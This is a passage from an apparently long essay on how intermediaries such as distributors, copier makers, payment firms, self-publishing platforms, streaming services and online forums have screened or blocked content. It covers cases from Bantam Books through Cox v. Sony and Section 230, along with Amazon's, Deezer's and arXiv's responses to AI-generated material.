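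The publishers sued, but Silverstein did not. Before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Brennan, again writing for the Court, answered that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The state's attorney general had conceded that several of the listed books were not obscene.

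Brennan was most troubled that the notices made prosecution largely unnecessary. The commission listed books without a hearing or a judge, whereas a criminal trial gives the defendant a chance to show that a book is lawful. The Court treated this as a prior restraint, meaning a block on publication or circulation before a court has found the material unlawful. The commission was supposed to protect the young, but adults also lost access to the books. Officials could still consult distributors privately if the purpose was genuinely to help them obey the law.

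The justices disagreed in their separate opinions, which FindLaw reproduces. Justice Tom Clark thought the Court had overreacted to some badly worded letters. Justice John Harlan, the only dissenter, considered juvenile delinquency a baffling problem and thought states should have room to experiment with it. He argued that a distributor or publisher who disagreed with the commission could ask a court for a ruling, or keep selling and wait for a prosecution.

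The publishers could use Harlan's remedy, as their suit showed, but Silverstein had little reason to. Brennan wrote in a footnote that a distributor who loses a few titles is unlikely to suffer enough to go to court, whereas a publisher has already spent money on the book and needs to sell it. For that reason the Court let the publishers sue over threats addressed to the distributor.

The ruling still governs official pressure on private businesses. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the justices held 9–0 in 2024 that the NRA had plausibly accused a New York financial regulator of coercing companies into dropping it because of its gun advocacy. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts that Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the case to Rhode Island's treatment of its distributors. But a federal appeals court dismissed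 the suit in 2025.

### Why distributors block too much

Smith and Silverstein faced the same incentive. Suppose a seller earns *g* from stocking a title, and a conviction would cost *F* in fines, legal fees and lost trade. If the chance of conviction is *p*, stocking the title pays only when

$$g > pF, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{g}{F}$$

Suppose a conviction would cost any of the following businesses $10,000.

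| Business | Earnings from the title | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | $20 | 0.2% |
| Wholesaler | $200 | 2% |
| Publisher | $5,000 | 50% |

If 100 doubtful titles each had a 5% chance of leading to a conviction, the publisher would sell them all, while the shop and the wholesaler would drop them all. Only about five would have ended in a conviction. The shop could read the books first, but several hours of reading would cost more than the $20 each title earns. A jail sentence raises *F* further, and an owner who dislikes risk will drop titles even below the limits in the table.

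Smith's case lowered *p* for books the seller had not read. A notice from the commission and then a visit from the police raised it again. The Comics Code also fits the formula if *F* includes boycotts and angry parents, because a wholesaler earned pennies on most comics but a great deal from Dell.

Kreimer adds reasons why the loss is hard to repair. A writer threatened with prosecution can cut the offending passage, but an intermediary usually finds it easier to drop the whole work. Readers and authors may never learn that anyone blocked it. An official who wants to suppress lawful material also has a motive to press the party least likely to resist. Kreimer argues that the Supreme Court understood this partly because it had seen how effective blacklists were in the entertainment industry in the McCarthy era.

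Magazines and cinemas faced the same problem as booksellers. In 1962 Justice Harlan observed that a magazine could not investigate all its advertisers. If one bad advertisement could keep an issue out of the mail, the magazine might turn away any advertiser whose goods the Post Office could conceivably object to. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that required censors to approve each film before a cinema could show it. A cinema owner's stake in any one film might be too small to justify a long lawsuit, so the Court required a prompt decision by a judge whenever a censor refused a film.

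Federal law forbade radio and television stations to censor candidates to whom they gave airtime, yet the stations could be sued for a candidate's libel. In 1959 the Supreme Court gave them immunity from such suits, reasoning that a station liable for a candidate's words would cut anything even faintly objectionable.

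## Copiers and desktop publishing, 1959–2005

Officials could pressure printers and wholesalers because writers had few other ways to reach a large audience. The office copier gave writers another way. Duplicators such as the mimeograph already existed, but someone had to type a stencil for each page. The Xerox 914, first shown in 1959, copied an existing page onto ordinary paper at the push of a button, making about seven copies a minute. Anyone with access to one could reproduce a document without showing it to a printer.

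In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst with access to a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, copied some 7,000 pages of it on a machine at a Los Angeles advertising agency. The *New York Times* began publishing the history in June 1971, and the government won court orders stopping first the *Times* and then the *Washington Post* from publishing it. Ellsberg had enough copies to supply other newspapers, which printed extracts while the orders were in force. By the end of June the Supreme Court had let both papers resume.

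Copied typescript still looked amateurish, and anyone who wanted neat columns and headlines needed a typesetter. In 1985, Aldus released PageMaker, a program for laying out pages on a Macintosh, and Apple began selling the $6,995 LaserWriter, which could print them sharply. Aldus's founder, Paul Brainerd, called this desktop publishing. One office could now write, lay out, print and copy a newsletter without a print shop's staff seeing it first.

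Libel and obscenity laws still applied, but police and plaintiffs had to find the author, and a photocopied pamphlet did not have to carry a name. Distribution was still a limit, because somebody had to hand the copies out, post them or persuade a shop to stock them, and a bookseller could refuse a pamphlet that no printer had seen. Most of this material circulated with no outside check. Nobody registered it, so nobody knows how much there was or how much of it did harm.

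### Copy shops, typewriters and tape recorders

Copyright owners had the strongest motive to restore a check on copying, because it cost them money. In the 1980s professors gave reading lists to Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, which copied and bound the chapters and sold the packets to students. Eight publishers sued over 12 excerpts sold at two New York shops. In *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991) a federal judge, Constance Baker Motley, rejected the company's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and awarded the publishers $510,000. Kinko's later stopped selling course packets.

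The judgment gave copy shops a reason to ask for proof of permission before their staff copied a book. It did little about customers who used the machines themselves. US copyright law already protected libraries from liability for copying on unsupervised machines, if each machine carried a copyright warning.

Romania's Communist government placed controls on the equipment. A decree of March 1983 required typewriter owners to apply to the police for a permit and submit a sample of the machine's type. The police could refuse people with criminal records or anyone they considered a danger to public order. Because each typewriter wears differently, the police could use a sample to trace an anonymous leaflet to a machine and its owner. Permit holders could still type leaflets, but the risk of being traced could deter them.

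A 1988 survey by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that 40% of Americans over the age of 10 had taped music in the past year. Each copy on ordinary tape sounded worse than the last, but digital recorders made perfect copies, and record companies feared that people would make endless copies of copies. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital recorders to build in a system that limits copying by reading a marker in the audio signal. A recorder would copy a purchased disc but mark the copy, and other recorders would not copy the marked version. Makers also paid a levy to the music industry, and in return consumers could tape for their own use without being sued.

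The Act did not cover general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover the Rio either, a portable player that took its music from a computer's hard drive. People switched to copying on computers, which had no such limit, and the duty on recorders soon mattered little.

### Building the check into the copier

Counterfeit money is the clearest case of toolmakers starting to block misuse of their tools. In *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that about 90% of fake US notes still came from lithographic presses. A counterfeiter had to print many notes to recover the cost of buying a press and learning to use it, and large batches usually left enough leads for the Secret Service to find the source.

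Colour copiers and printers meant counterfeiters no longer needed that scale. The value of fakes made on office copiers rose from $1 million in 1990 to between $6 million and $8 million in 1992. In nine months of 1992 and 1993, the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases of inkjet counterfeiting, totalling 2,283 notes. Of the 115 cases that involved $20 notes, 23 were detected from a single note. The council concluded that the greatest threat was the casual counterfeiter, perhaps an office worker who needed a few hundred dollars, because such people were too numerous and scattered to trace. It suggested putting deterrents into the notes or the copying equipment.

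European central banks had the same worry and were already talking to the manufacturers, nearly all of them Japanese. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, describes their agreement. The manufacturers feared that regulators would restrict their products, so their trade association proposed a "voluntary arrangement". From about 1993, colour copiers and laser printers added a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. Police who scanned a fake note could run a program that identified the manufacturer, which would then identify the machine free of charge. By 1998, about 23 countries had the program.

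The dots do not prevent printing, but they make it easier to punish people afterwards, much as the printer's name on a book did under the Act of 1662. Unlike those printers, the owners of the machines did not know about the marks. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, decoded one version. Its announcement, *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, explained that the dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The same code can be used to trace leaflets as well as forged banknotes, and by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. AI companies now use a related method when they mark files as made by a model, though most of those marks identify the tool and not the user.

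Copiers also came to reject banknotes outright. In a one-page note of 2002, *The EURion Constellation*, the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out how some of them detected banknotes. These carried a pattern of five circles, each 1 mm across and usually yellow. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so the circles appear dark in the blue part of a scanned image. The copier looks for marks of the right size, whatever the rest of the design, and won't copy the page if five of them lie in the right arrangement.

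In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10 countries authorised a different system to deter counterfeiting with home computers, scanners and printers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has 36 members, developed it. According to the trade publication Currency News, the system relies mainly on a digital watermark, a change to a note's design that software can detect. The central banks gave the code to software and equipment makers free of charge.

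Adobe built the code into its image editor Photoshop CS, released in October 2003. *Photoshop and CDS*, Adobe's explanation, says the code prevents customers from opening detailed images of banknotes. The public learned about it the following January. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the code, and that a Federal Reserve spokeswoman, citing confidentiality agreements, would not say how many companies used it. The group says its system cannot track users, which sets it apart from the dots. Both the code and the dots came from private agreements between central banks and companies, so no legislature had to approve them, and customers who did not know about them could not object.

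### What the counterfeit figures show

Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the fake notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). The report puts the worldwide share in 2005 at nearly 35% in one chapter and 40% in another. The Secret Service amounts published alongside the lower figure work out to 40%. Among counterfeiting operations that agents shut down, the share using digital equipment rose from under 20% in 1995 to 93% in 2001.

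The 1995 figure may be too low for a fair comparison. If the total value of detected fakes in 1992 lay between the totals for 1991 and 1993, copiers already accounted for roughly 4% to 8% of the 1992 total. The worldwide share also rose partly because other counterfeiting shrank. Foreign police seized $350 million in fake dollars in 1995 and $20 million in 2005, after the Secret Service helped to close large operations, particularly in Colombia. Even so, home counterfeiting in the United States grew too much for measurement problems to explain the increase.

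Counterfeiting continued after the blocks on copying banknotes arrived. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reported Secret Service figures showing that inkjet and laser printers accounted for nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeit money recovered in the United States in the previous fiscal year. One woman soaked real $5 notes in degreaser, scrubbed off the ink and reprinted them as $50 and $100 notes on a Hewlett-Packard printer.

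The share might have risen faster without the blocks, so its rise does not prove that they failed. The number of fakes reaching the public is a better test. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, gives the value of fakes passed in the United States and the rate at which Federal Reserve Banks found suspected fake $100 notes in the cash they processed.

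| Fiscal year | Fakes passed in the US ($ million) | Suspected fakes per million $100 notes processed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| 2004 | 43.4 | 21.1 |
| 2008 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| 2012 | 80.6 | 12.3 |
| 2016 | 81.6 | 11.4 |
| 2020 | 99.6 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 102.0 | 7.6 |

The value of fakes passed grew about 2.5 times, while the value of dollars in circulation more than quadrupled. Judson estimates that about one note in 80,000 in domestic circulation is now fake, compared with an estimate of one in 10,000 for 2005. Some of that drop comes from a change in the estimate, because investigators are now more confident that a fake survives for only about a month.

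Judson credits more secure notes and public education and does not mention copy blocks. The timing supports her for $100 notes, whose detection rate had already halved by fiscal 2004, which began the month Adobe released Photoshop CS. Professionals also make most of the fake $100s, and a block in office software is less likely to stop them than other counterfeiters. The blocks might have had more effect on the $20 note, which casual counterfeiters usually copied, but old designs remained legal tender, so someone could still copy a note without the newer features.

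The National Research Council thought that blocks "undoubtedly" deterred casual counterfeiting but would not stop a determined hacker. It had no measurement of the deterrent effect. *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) explains that one is hard to get because abandoned attempts to print notes leave no trace to count.

In the same study, the council used a simple model to compare checks at production with checks at the shop counter. In its example, feature A of a banknote deters 10% of people from making a fake and stops 90% of attempts to spend one, while feature B deters 90% and stops 10%. Fakes enter circulation at the same rate either way, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. But cashiers catch circulating fakes sooner with feature A, so under the council's assumptions it leaves a third as much fake money in circulation. The council invented these numbers for illustration,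 and a copy block need not make fakes any easier to spend. Still, the example shows how a later check can reduce the amount of fake money in circulation more than an equally strict one at the tool.

The blocks probably stopped some impulsive counterfeiters, but nobody has shown how many. There is stronger evidence that better notes and people who check them help prevent counterfeiting.

### Why a banknote suits a toolmaker

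Banknotes were very easy to detect. Central banks issue a limited number of designs and know each one before the public does. They could also change the notes to make detection easier, as they did by adding the circles and the watermark. A copier can search for a known mark without interpreting the page. Detecting libel would require establishing whether a statement was true, and detecting pirated books would require establishing whether the owner had given permission.

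Copying money is also seldom lawful, so a wrong refusal rarely does much harm. Adobe notes, however, that some countries allow reproduction for particular purposes, and the central banks' website directs people with a lawful reason to images they may use. An artist or teacher may have to get images there, but few other customers will notice the block.

Errors on ordinary pages matter more because machines handle so many of them. In 1993 the council estimated that Americans would make about 2 billion colour copies in 1994. A banknote detector that wrongly stopped one page in 100,000 would have interrupted 20,000 harmless jobs that year. A detector for obscene pictures that wrongly stopped one page in 100 would have interrupted 20 million, with no staff at the machine to overrule it.

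The industry's structure also helped, because a central bank could reach most of the market through one Japanese trade association, and the makers wanted to avoid regulation. In Kraakman's terms, the gatekeepers could detect the misconduct easily, and direct penalties had become less effective against scattered amateurs. Only his condition that gatekeepers reliably prevent the misconduct was in doubt, because a counterfeiter could use an older machine or a program without the code.

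### The recorder maker's defence

For most other content, American courts have refused to hold the makers of copying tools responsible for what their customers do. The leading case began in 1976, when Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a video recorder that people used to tape television programmes. The studios argued that Sony had contributed to its customers' copyright infringement by selling them the recorders.

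In *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law, under which a seller of an ordinary product is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. He held that the maker of copying equipment is likewise not liable if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses. The Betamax met that test because most owners taped a programme to watch it later, which the Court considered fair use, and because some broadcasters did not object to taping. Sony also had no dealings with most owners after the sale, so it could not supervise them. A ruling for the studios would have given copyright owners a say over whether the public could buy the machine at all.

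Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought the maker could be liable if people used the product almost entirely to infringe. The difference from the majority's test matters for a tool with a few lawful uses and many unlawful ones.

An expert for the film and music companies estimated that nearly 90% of the files available through the file-sharing program Grokster and similar software were copyrighted. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court nevertheless left the *Sony* rule in place and decided the case on the company's intentions. It held that a firm that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable, whatever lawful uses the product has. Grokster had courted former users of Napster, which the courts had already stopped from trading copyrighted songs, and its advertising revenue rose with use of the program. It had also not tried to filter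 out copyrighted files. The justices added that a failure to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent, so toolmakers had no general duty to build in a check.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, tested that position against an internet provider that knew a great deal about its customers. Music companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement on its customers' accounts. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts the companies' argument that Cox kept repeat infringers connected for the subscription money while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new calculation of the damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

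The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding of liability. Contributory infringement requires intent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or that its service was "tailored to" infringement. Neither applied to Cox. Internet access has many lawful uses, and continuing to serve customers a company knows are infringing does not establish intent. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that lower courts had for decades accepted theories of liability based on knowledge.

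The ruling went further than *Sony* in one respect, because Sony could not see what its customers taped, whereas Cox could identify an account and disconnect it. Under the obscenity rule of 1959, a bookseller lost his protection once he knew what a book contained, but an internet provider can now keep its protection after receiving thousands of notices. There are good reasons to treat the two differently. A notice is an accusation that no court has examined, and disconnecting a household also cuts everyone in it off from lawful material. But the ruling leaves a provider little legal reason to act even when the accusations are right. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but did not want to close off other forms of liability. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she would have kept the older test of whether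 a company had materially contributed to the infringement.

*Cox* is a copyright ruling that limits what courts may infer from existing law. Congress can still require toolmakers to install a check, as it did with audio recorders in 1992, and companies can still agree to one, as the copier makers did with the central banks. How far the ruling protects AI developers is a separate question, because their models produce content instead of copying or carrying what a customer supplies.

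## Self-publishing, 2000–2026

Someone still had to carry a photocopied pamphlet to readers. In the early 2000s, companies such as Lulu took over that job with print on demand, printing each copy only after a customer ordered it. With no print run or warehouse to pay for, a title that sells three copies can still make a little money. In 2007 Amazon opened a similar route for e-books, now called Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). An author uploads a text and a cover, sets a price, and can usually have the book on sale within three days.

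Publishing houses employ editors to choose among manuscripts because every book they accept costs them money. An online shop spends almost nothing to add a title, so it has no business reason to choose. But editors also caught some libels, thefts and frauds while reading manuscripts, and self-published books don't get that check.

The remaining safeguard was the shop's own screening, done partly by software and partly in response to complaints. In its *Guide to Kindle Content Quality*, Amazon promises to pass readers' reports of problems on to the author. Amazon's *Content Guidelines for Books* forbids descriptions that mislead customers and content that is "typically disappointing to customers". A customer who has bought the book is often the first person able to tell that it breaks either rule.

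Nobody knows exactly how many books authors publish themselves. The usual measure is the number of ISBNs, the book trade's identifying numbers, which the company Bowker issues in the United States.

| Year | ISBNs for self-published books |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 152,978 |
| 2015 | 727,125 |
| 2016 | 786,935 |
| 2018 | 1,551,391 |
| 2021 | 2,298,004 |
| 2024 | about 2.5 million |
| 2025 | 3,529,000 |

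The first two figures come from Bowker (2016), and those for 2018 and 2021 come from Publishers Weekly (2023). The last two come from Holloway's *US Book Output Tops 4 Million Driven by Self-Publishing* and Book Marketing Buzz Blog (2026). The blog points out that a title issued as a hardback, a paperback, an e-book and an audiobook counts four times, but Publishers Weekly explained in its report on the 2016 total that the count omits e-books published through KDP, which carry Amazon's own identifiers. A jump in 2019 came from one platform's bulk order. The table therefore shows the direction of change fairly well but is a poor guide to the number of books.

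Even if half of the 2025 numbers were duplicate formats, a shop that received the rest would need about 2,400 people to read them all, at two books a day each, every day of the year.

Three companies (Smashwords, CreateSpace and Lulu) still helped publish more than 75% of self-published titles with ISBNs, according to ProQuest (2014), which then owned Bowker. All three needed a way to take customers' money.

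### PayPal and Smashwords, 2012

Smashwords sold independent authors' e-books and took payments through PayPal. On 18 February 2012 PayPal emailed Smashwords' founder, Mark Coker, giving him until 24 February to "correct" certain erotic titles or PayPal would limit the shop's account. According to Publishers Weekly, PayPal named rape, bestiality and incest in the email, and explained that its banks and the credit card associations prohibited such content. PayPal left Smashwords to work out which books it meant. On the afternoon of the deadline Smashwords changed its terms of service and asked all its erotica authors to remove the offending work.

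PayPal's demand covered a lot of fiction. The forbidden themes included "pseudo-incest", rape fantasies and sex with non-human fantasy characters, according to *PayPal Lifts Ban on Erotic Content* (2012) by CBLDF, a legal defence fund for comics. TechRadar's *PayPal clarifies position on 'obscene' ebooks* reported that other e-book shops received the same ultimatum.

Payment is a chokepoint because each company in the chain can lose much of its business over a small part of it. The card networks set rules for banks, the banks hold PayPal to them, PayPal holds the shop to them, and the shop holds its authors to them. Suppose the disputed books bring in 2% of a shop's sales and PayPal handles 60%. Keeping the books risks the 60% to save the 2%, so the shop should drop them if the chance of losing PayPal exceeds about 3%. Authors of cookery books and other undisputed titles would also lose sales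 if PayPal closed the account. PayPal had a similar reason to comply with the banks, since it earned very little from any one shop.

In 1963 publishers could sue over Rhode Island's pressure on their wholesaler because it came from a state commission. PayPal, however, was a private company enforcing a contract, and EFF complained that its policy left readers little recourse in the courts. The Authors Guild and the National Coalition Against Censorship objected to middlemen's power over what people could read.

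Coker met PayPal at its San Jose offices on 12 March. The next day PayPal limited the ban to e-books with "potentially illegal images", according to *PayPal reverses course on e-book sales ban* (2012), and kept its prohibition on child pornography. Text-only books were allowed again. OpenNet Initiative's *PayPal Backs Off on "Erotica" Policy After Criticism of Censorship* noted that PayPal would also judge books one by one instead of banning whole categories. Smashwords went back to its old terms.

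PayPal changed its position in 24 days, so the card companies' rules were probably less strict than its first email implied. In Smashwords' *PayPal Revises Policies to Allow Legal Fiction* (2012), Coker called the outcome a precedent that would stop payment companies from censoring legal fiction. The change protected his authors, but PayPal had yielded to publicity and kept the power to cut off shops. Card networks later used the same power against video sites.

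### The withdrawals of October 2013

The next crisis began when the online magazine *The Kernel* found self-published e-books about rape and incest for sale at the major shops. On 13 October 2013 the *Mail on Sunday* reported that a search for "daddy" on the website of WHSmith, a British chain of newsagents and bookshops, showed explicit books next to children's stories. The newspaper found more than 60 pornographic titles, according to City AM's *WH Smith shuts its website to remove pornographic ebooks*, and some were also on sale at Amazon, Waterstones and Barnes & Noble.

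WHSmith's e-books came from Kobo, a Canadian company that let authors publish directly, so nobody at WHSmith had chosen these books. Waterstones told reporters that it took its listings from central databases. The Bookseller reported that Kobo blamed "a select group of publishers and authors" who had broken its rules.

The companies responded in very different ways:

1. Amazon and Barnes & Noble removed the abuse-themed books that people had brought to their attention.
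2. WHSmith took its entire website offline, including the pages that sold printed books.
3. Kobo deleted selected titles at first. By 15 October it had withdrawn every self-published e-book from its UK store, and Writer Beware's *Thoughts on the Great Erotica Panic of 2013* (2013) recorded that the suspension had spread to Australia and New Zealand.
4. WHSmith's site was back by 17 October with printed books only, according to Cader (2013), in *WH Smith Back Online*. Kobo hoped to restore most of its catalogue by 19 October, after screening it largely by software.
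5. By 29 October WHSmith was selling e-books again but no self-published ones, as Books+Publishing's *WH Smith relaunches ebookstore without self-published titles* (2013) reported.

This was the kind of over-blocking that worried the Supreme Court in Smith's case, though here the pressure came from newspapers rather than a prosecutor. If Kobo had only 10,000 self-published titles in Britain, 60 bad ones would have been 0.6% of the total. Kobo's self-published writers of cookery books and detective stories lost their sales for days, and those who sold through WHSmith lost them for longer.

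Kobo withdrew books by publisher because its database recorded who had published a book but not what happened in the story. An explicit novel from an established publisher could stay on sale. To a shop that did not read the books it sold, a publisher's name had been an easy sign that someone else had read them, and self-published books lacked that sign. Amazon removed only the reported titles, which spared innocent authors but left on sale any abusive book that journalists had not found.

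### Amazon's limits on AI-written books

The time it took to write a book put some limit on the number of self-published books until generative AI arrived. Luminare Press (2023), a self-publishing company, described two cases from that year. Days after wildfires in Maui, Hawaii, an AI-generated book about them was on sale at Amazon and briefly became a best-seller. The writer Jane Friedman found books for sale under her name that she had not written and that were probably AI-generated. Amazon removed the books in both cases.

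On 6 September 2023 Amazon began requiring authors to declare AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a book through Kindle Direct Publishing. Publishers Weekly explained that such work still counts as AI-generated even if the author edits it heavily. Authors who write the work themselves and use AI only to improve it need not declare anything. Amazon keeps this distinction in its current guidelines and holds authors responsible for checking that both kinds of work follow its rules and respect copyright.

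The declaration helps Amazon more than its customers. According to *KDP AI Content Policy*, a guide from the software vendor ScribeCount, readers can't see the declaration and it doesn't affect a book's ranking. Authors therefore lose little by declaring AI content.

Also in September 2023, Amazon limited authors to three new titles a day, and Self Pub Hub's *KDP AI Rules 2026* still gives that figure. The limit allows 1,095 books a year, far more than any novelist writes, so it affects only people who produce books in bulk. Amazon can slow them down without reading anything. The limit would not have stopped the Maui book, which was a single title.

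### Deezer's labels

The French music-streaming service Deezer tries to detect AI-generated music itself instead of relying on a declaration. Music generators such as Suno and Udio leave traces in the audio that people usually can't hear but software can detect. Deezer began scanning for them in January 2025, when it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 10% of all deliveries. The number reached 75,000 a day, or 44%, by April 2026, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October it was nearly 90,000, more than half of the total on peak days.

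Deezer accepts AI-generated tracks but leaves them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Since June 2025 it has also labelled albums that contain them. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that Deezer had kept more than 42 million tracks out of recommendations by August 2026.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the company's detection software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human recordings. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than nine. A classifier can be this accurate because it answers a narrow question, as a copier does when it checks for banknotes. Deezer does not usually label songs that combine human and AI work, and it labels a whole album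 if even one track is fully AI-generated.

These tracks account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, meant to collect royalties. Genuine listening to them was therefore perhaps 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer's rules helped keep that share low. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of respondents could not tell two AI songs from a real one, so some listeners would presumably have played more AI music if Deezer had recommended it.

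Fraudulent streams made up 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025, and AI tracks could have accounted for at most about a third of them.

In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. The second rule is hard on honest uploaders, because Deezer makes AI tracks difficult to find and then removes them for having no listeners. Deezer also plans to add a setting by the end of 2026 that lets users hide AI music from their search results.

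### arXiv's cap

arXiv can't sort papers by whether AI helped to write them, because it permits disclosed AI use in work that meets its standards. Its volunteer moderators have to judge the papers themselves. Gault (2026) describes how arXiv tightened its rules before it turned to rationing. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, when an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it said it would ban people who submitted AI "slop" for a year.

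arXiv's cap of October 2026 limits each person to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors sent in many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

Submissions to arXiv still rose under the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, so the daily rate grew by only about 1%. The cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and at two papers each, October's total required at least 21,000 submitters. The total is also a weak test of the cap, because arXiv wanted to save its moderators' time. The number of support tickets or the wait for a decision would be better measures,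 but one month is too short to judge either.

Avasthi argues that the cap burdens the wrong people. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit of two, so authors have a reason to hold back work that a moderator might reject. A paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers, can rotate its submitters, as telescoper expects large collaborations to do. Fifty co-authors can together submit 100 papers a month, while a researcher working alone can submit two. The cap also covers every subject, although submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while those in other categories doubled.

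Avasthi would rather arXiv use software to check each paper's statistics against its data, and process papers faster if they link to their data and code. That would target bad papers more directly than a cap does. But arXiv would first have to build the tools, and Boboris presented the cap as a way to gain time to do so. Linked data and code will also prove less as AI systems get better at producing them.

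The limit does little harm to most honest authors. Someone with three finished papers can post the third a month later, whereas Kobo's authors lost sales they could not recover. A subject ban is harsher while it lasts. SocArXiv, a similar repository for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to Cohen (2026). Good papers among them had to wait or be posted elsewhere.

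Rationing works best against people who need volume, such as paper mills and uploaders of junk books, though they can get around it by using more names. It does little against someone who needs to publish only one harmful thing. Even with Amazon's daily limit, Jane Friedman would have had to find out for herself that the shop was selling fake books under her name.

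## User uploads, 1991–2026

Before most Americans had used the web, people posted messages on subscription services such as CompuServe and Prodigy. Neither company knew whether courts would treat it like a bookseller, liable only for material it knew about, or like a newspaper, liable for everything it prints.

CompuServe carried a newsletter called *Rumorville* in its Journalism Forum, which an outside firm managed. Cubby, a competitor of the newsletter, sued CompuServe over statements in it. In 1991 a federal judge in New York, Peter Leisure, compared CompuServe to "an electronic, for-profit library" that could no more examine every publication than a newsstand could. Relying on *Smith v. California*, he held that CompuServe would be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the libel. CompuServe won because it had never seen the text before publication. In *The CompuServe Case*,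 Godwin (1992) welcomed the ruling for services where users post freely, and noted in passing that Prodigy was not one of them.

Prodigy advertised itself as a family network. Its software screened every post for offensive language, and contractors called Board Leaders could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued. Prodigy argued that it could not review 60,000 messages a day by hand. At 30 seconds each, that would have taken about 63 people working full time, and none of them could have told from the message whether the brokerage was crooked. (Its founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

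In May 1995, Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, ruled against Prodigy in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. He agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores, but held that Prodigy had lost that status through its "conscious choice" to control what people posted. He did not expect other services to stop moderating, because he thought customers would pay enough for a cleaner board to cover the added risk.

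Lawyers drew a less hopeful lesson. Arnold & Porter (2022) note that a service that moderated anything could be held liable for all its users' posts, including those it had never looked at. If Prodigy's staff deleted 500 ugly messages and missed one libel, the deletions counted as evidence against the company. Prodigy eventually apologised and Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit, according to the Digital Media Law Project, but Congress had already taken up the problem.

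### Section 230

Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward". He and Ron Wyden, then also in the House, proposed the provision that became Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996. The conference committee stated that one purpose of the provision was to overrule the Prodigy decision (quoted in Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The law protects online services in two main ways. It bars anyone from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material.

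Courts soon read the first protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the attack and told buyers to telephone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one appeared. He sued, arguing that Section 230 mentioned only publishers and that AOL was a distributor that knew about the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected distributors too. Most other appeals courts adopted its reasoning, though some recent rulings have moved away from it.

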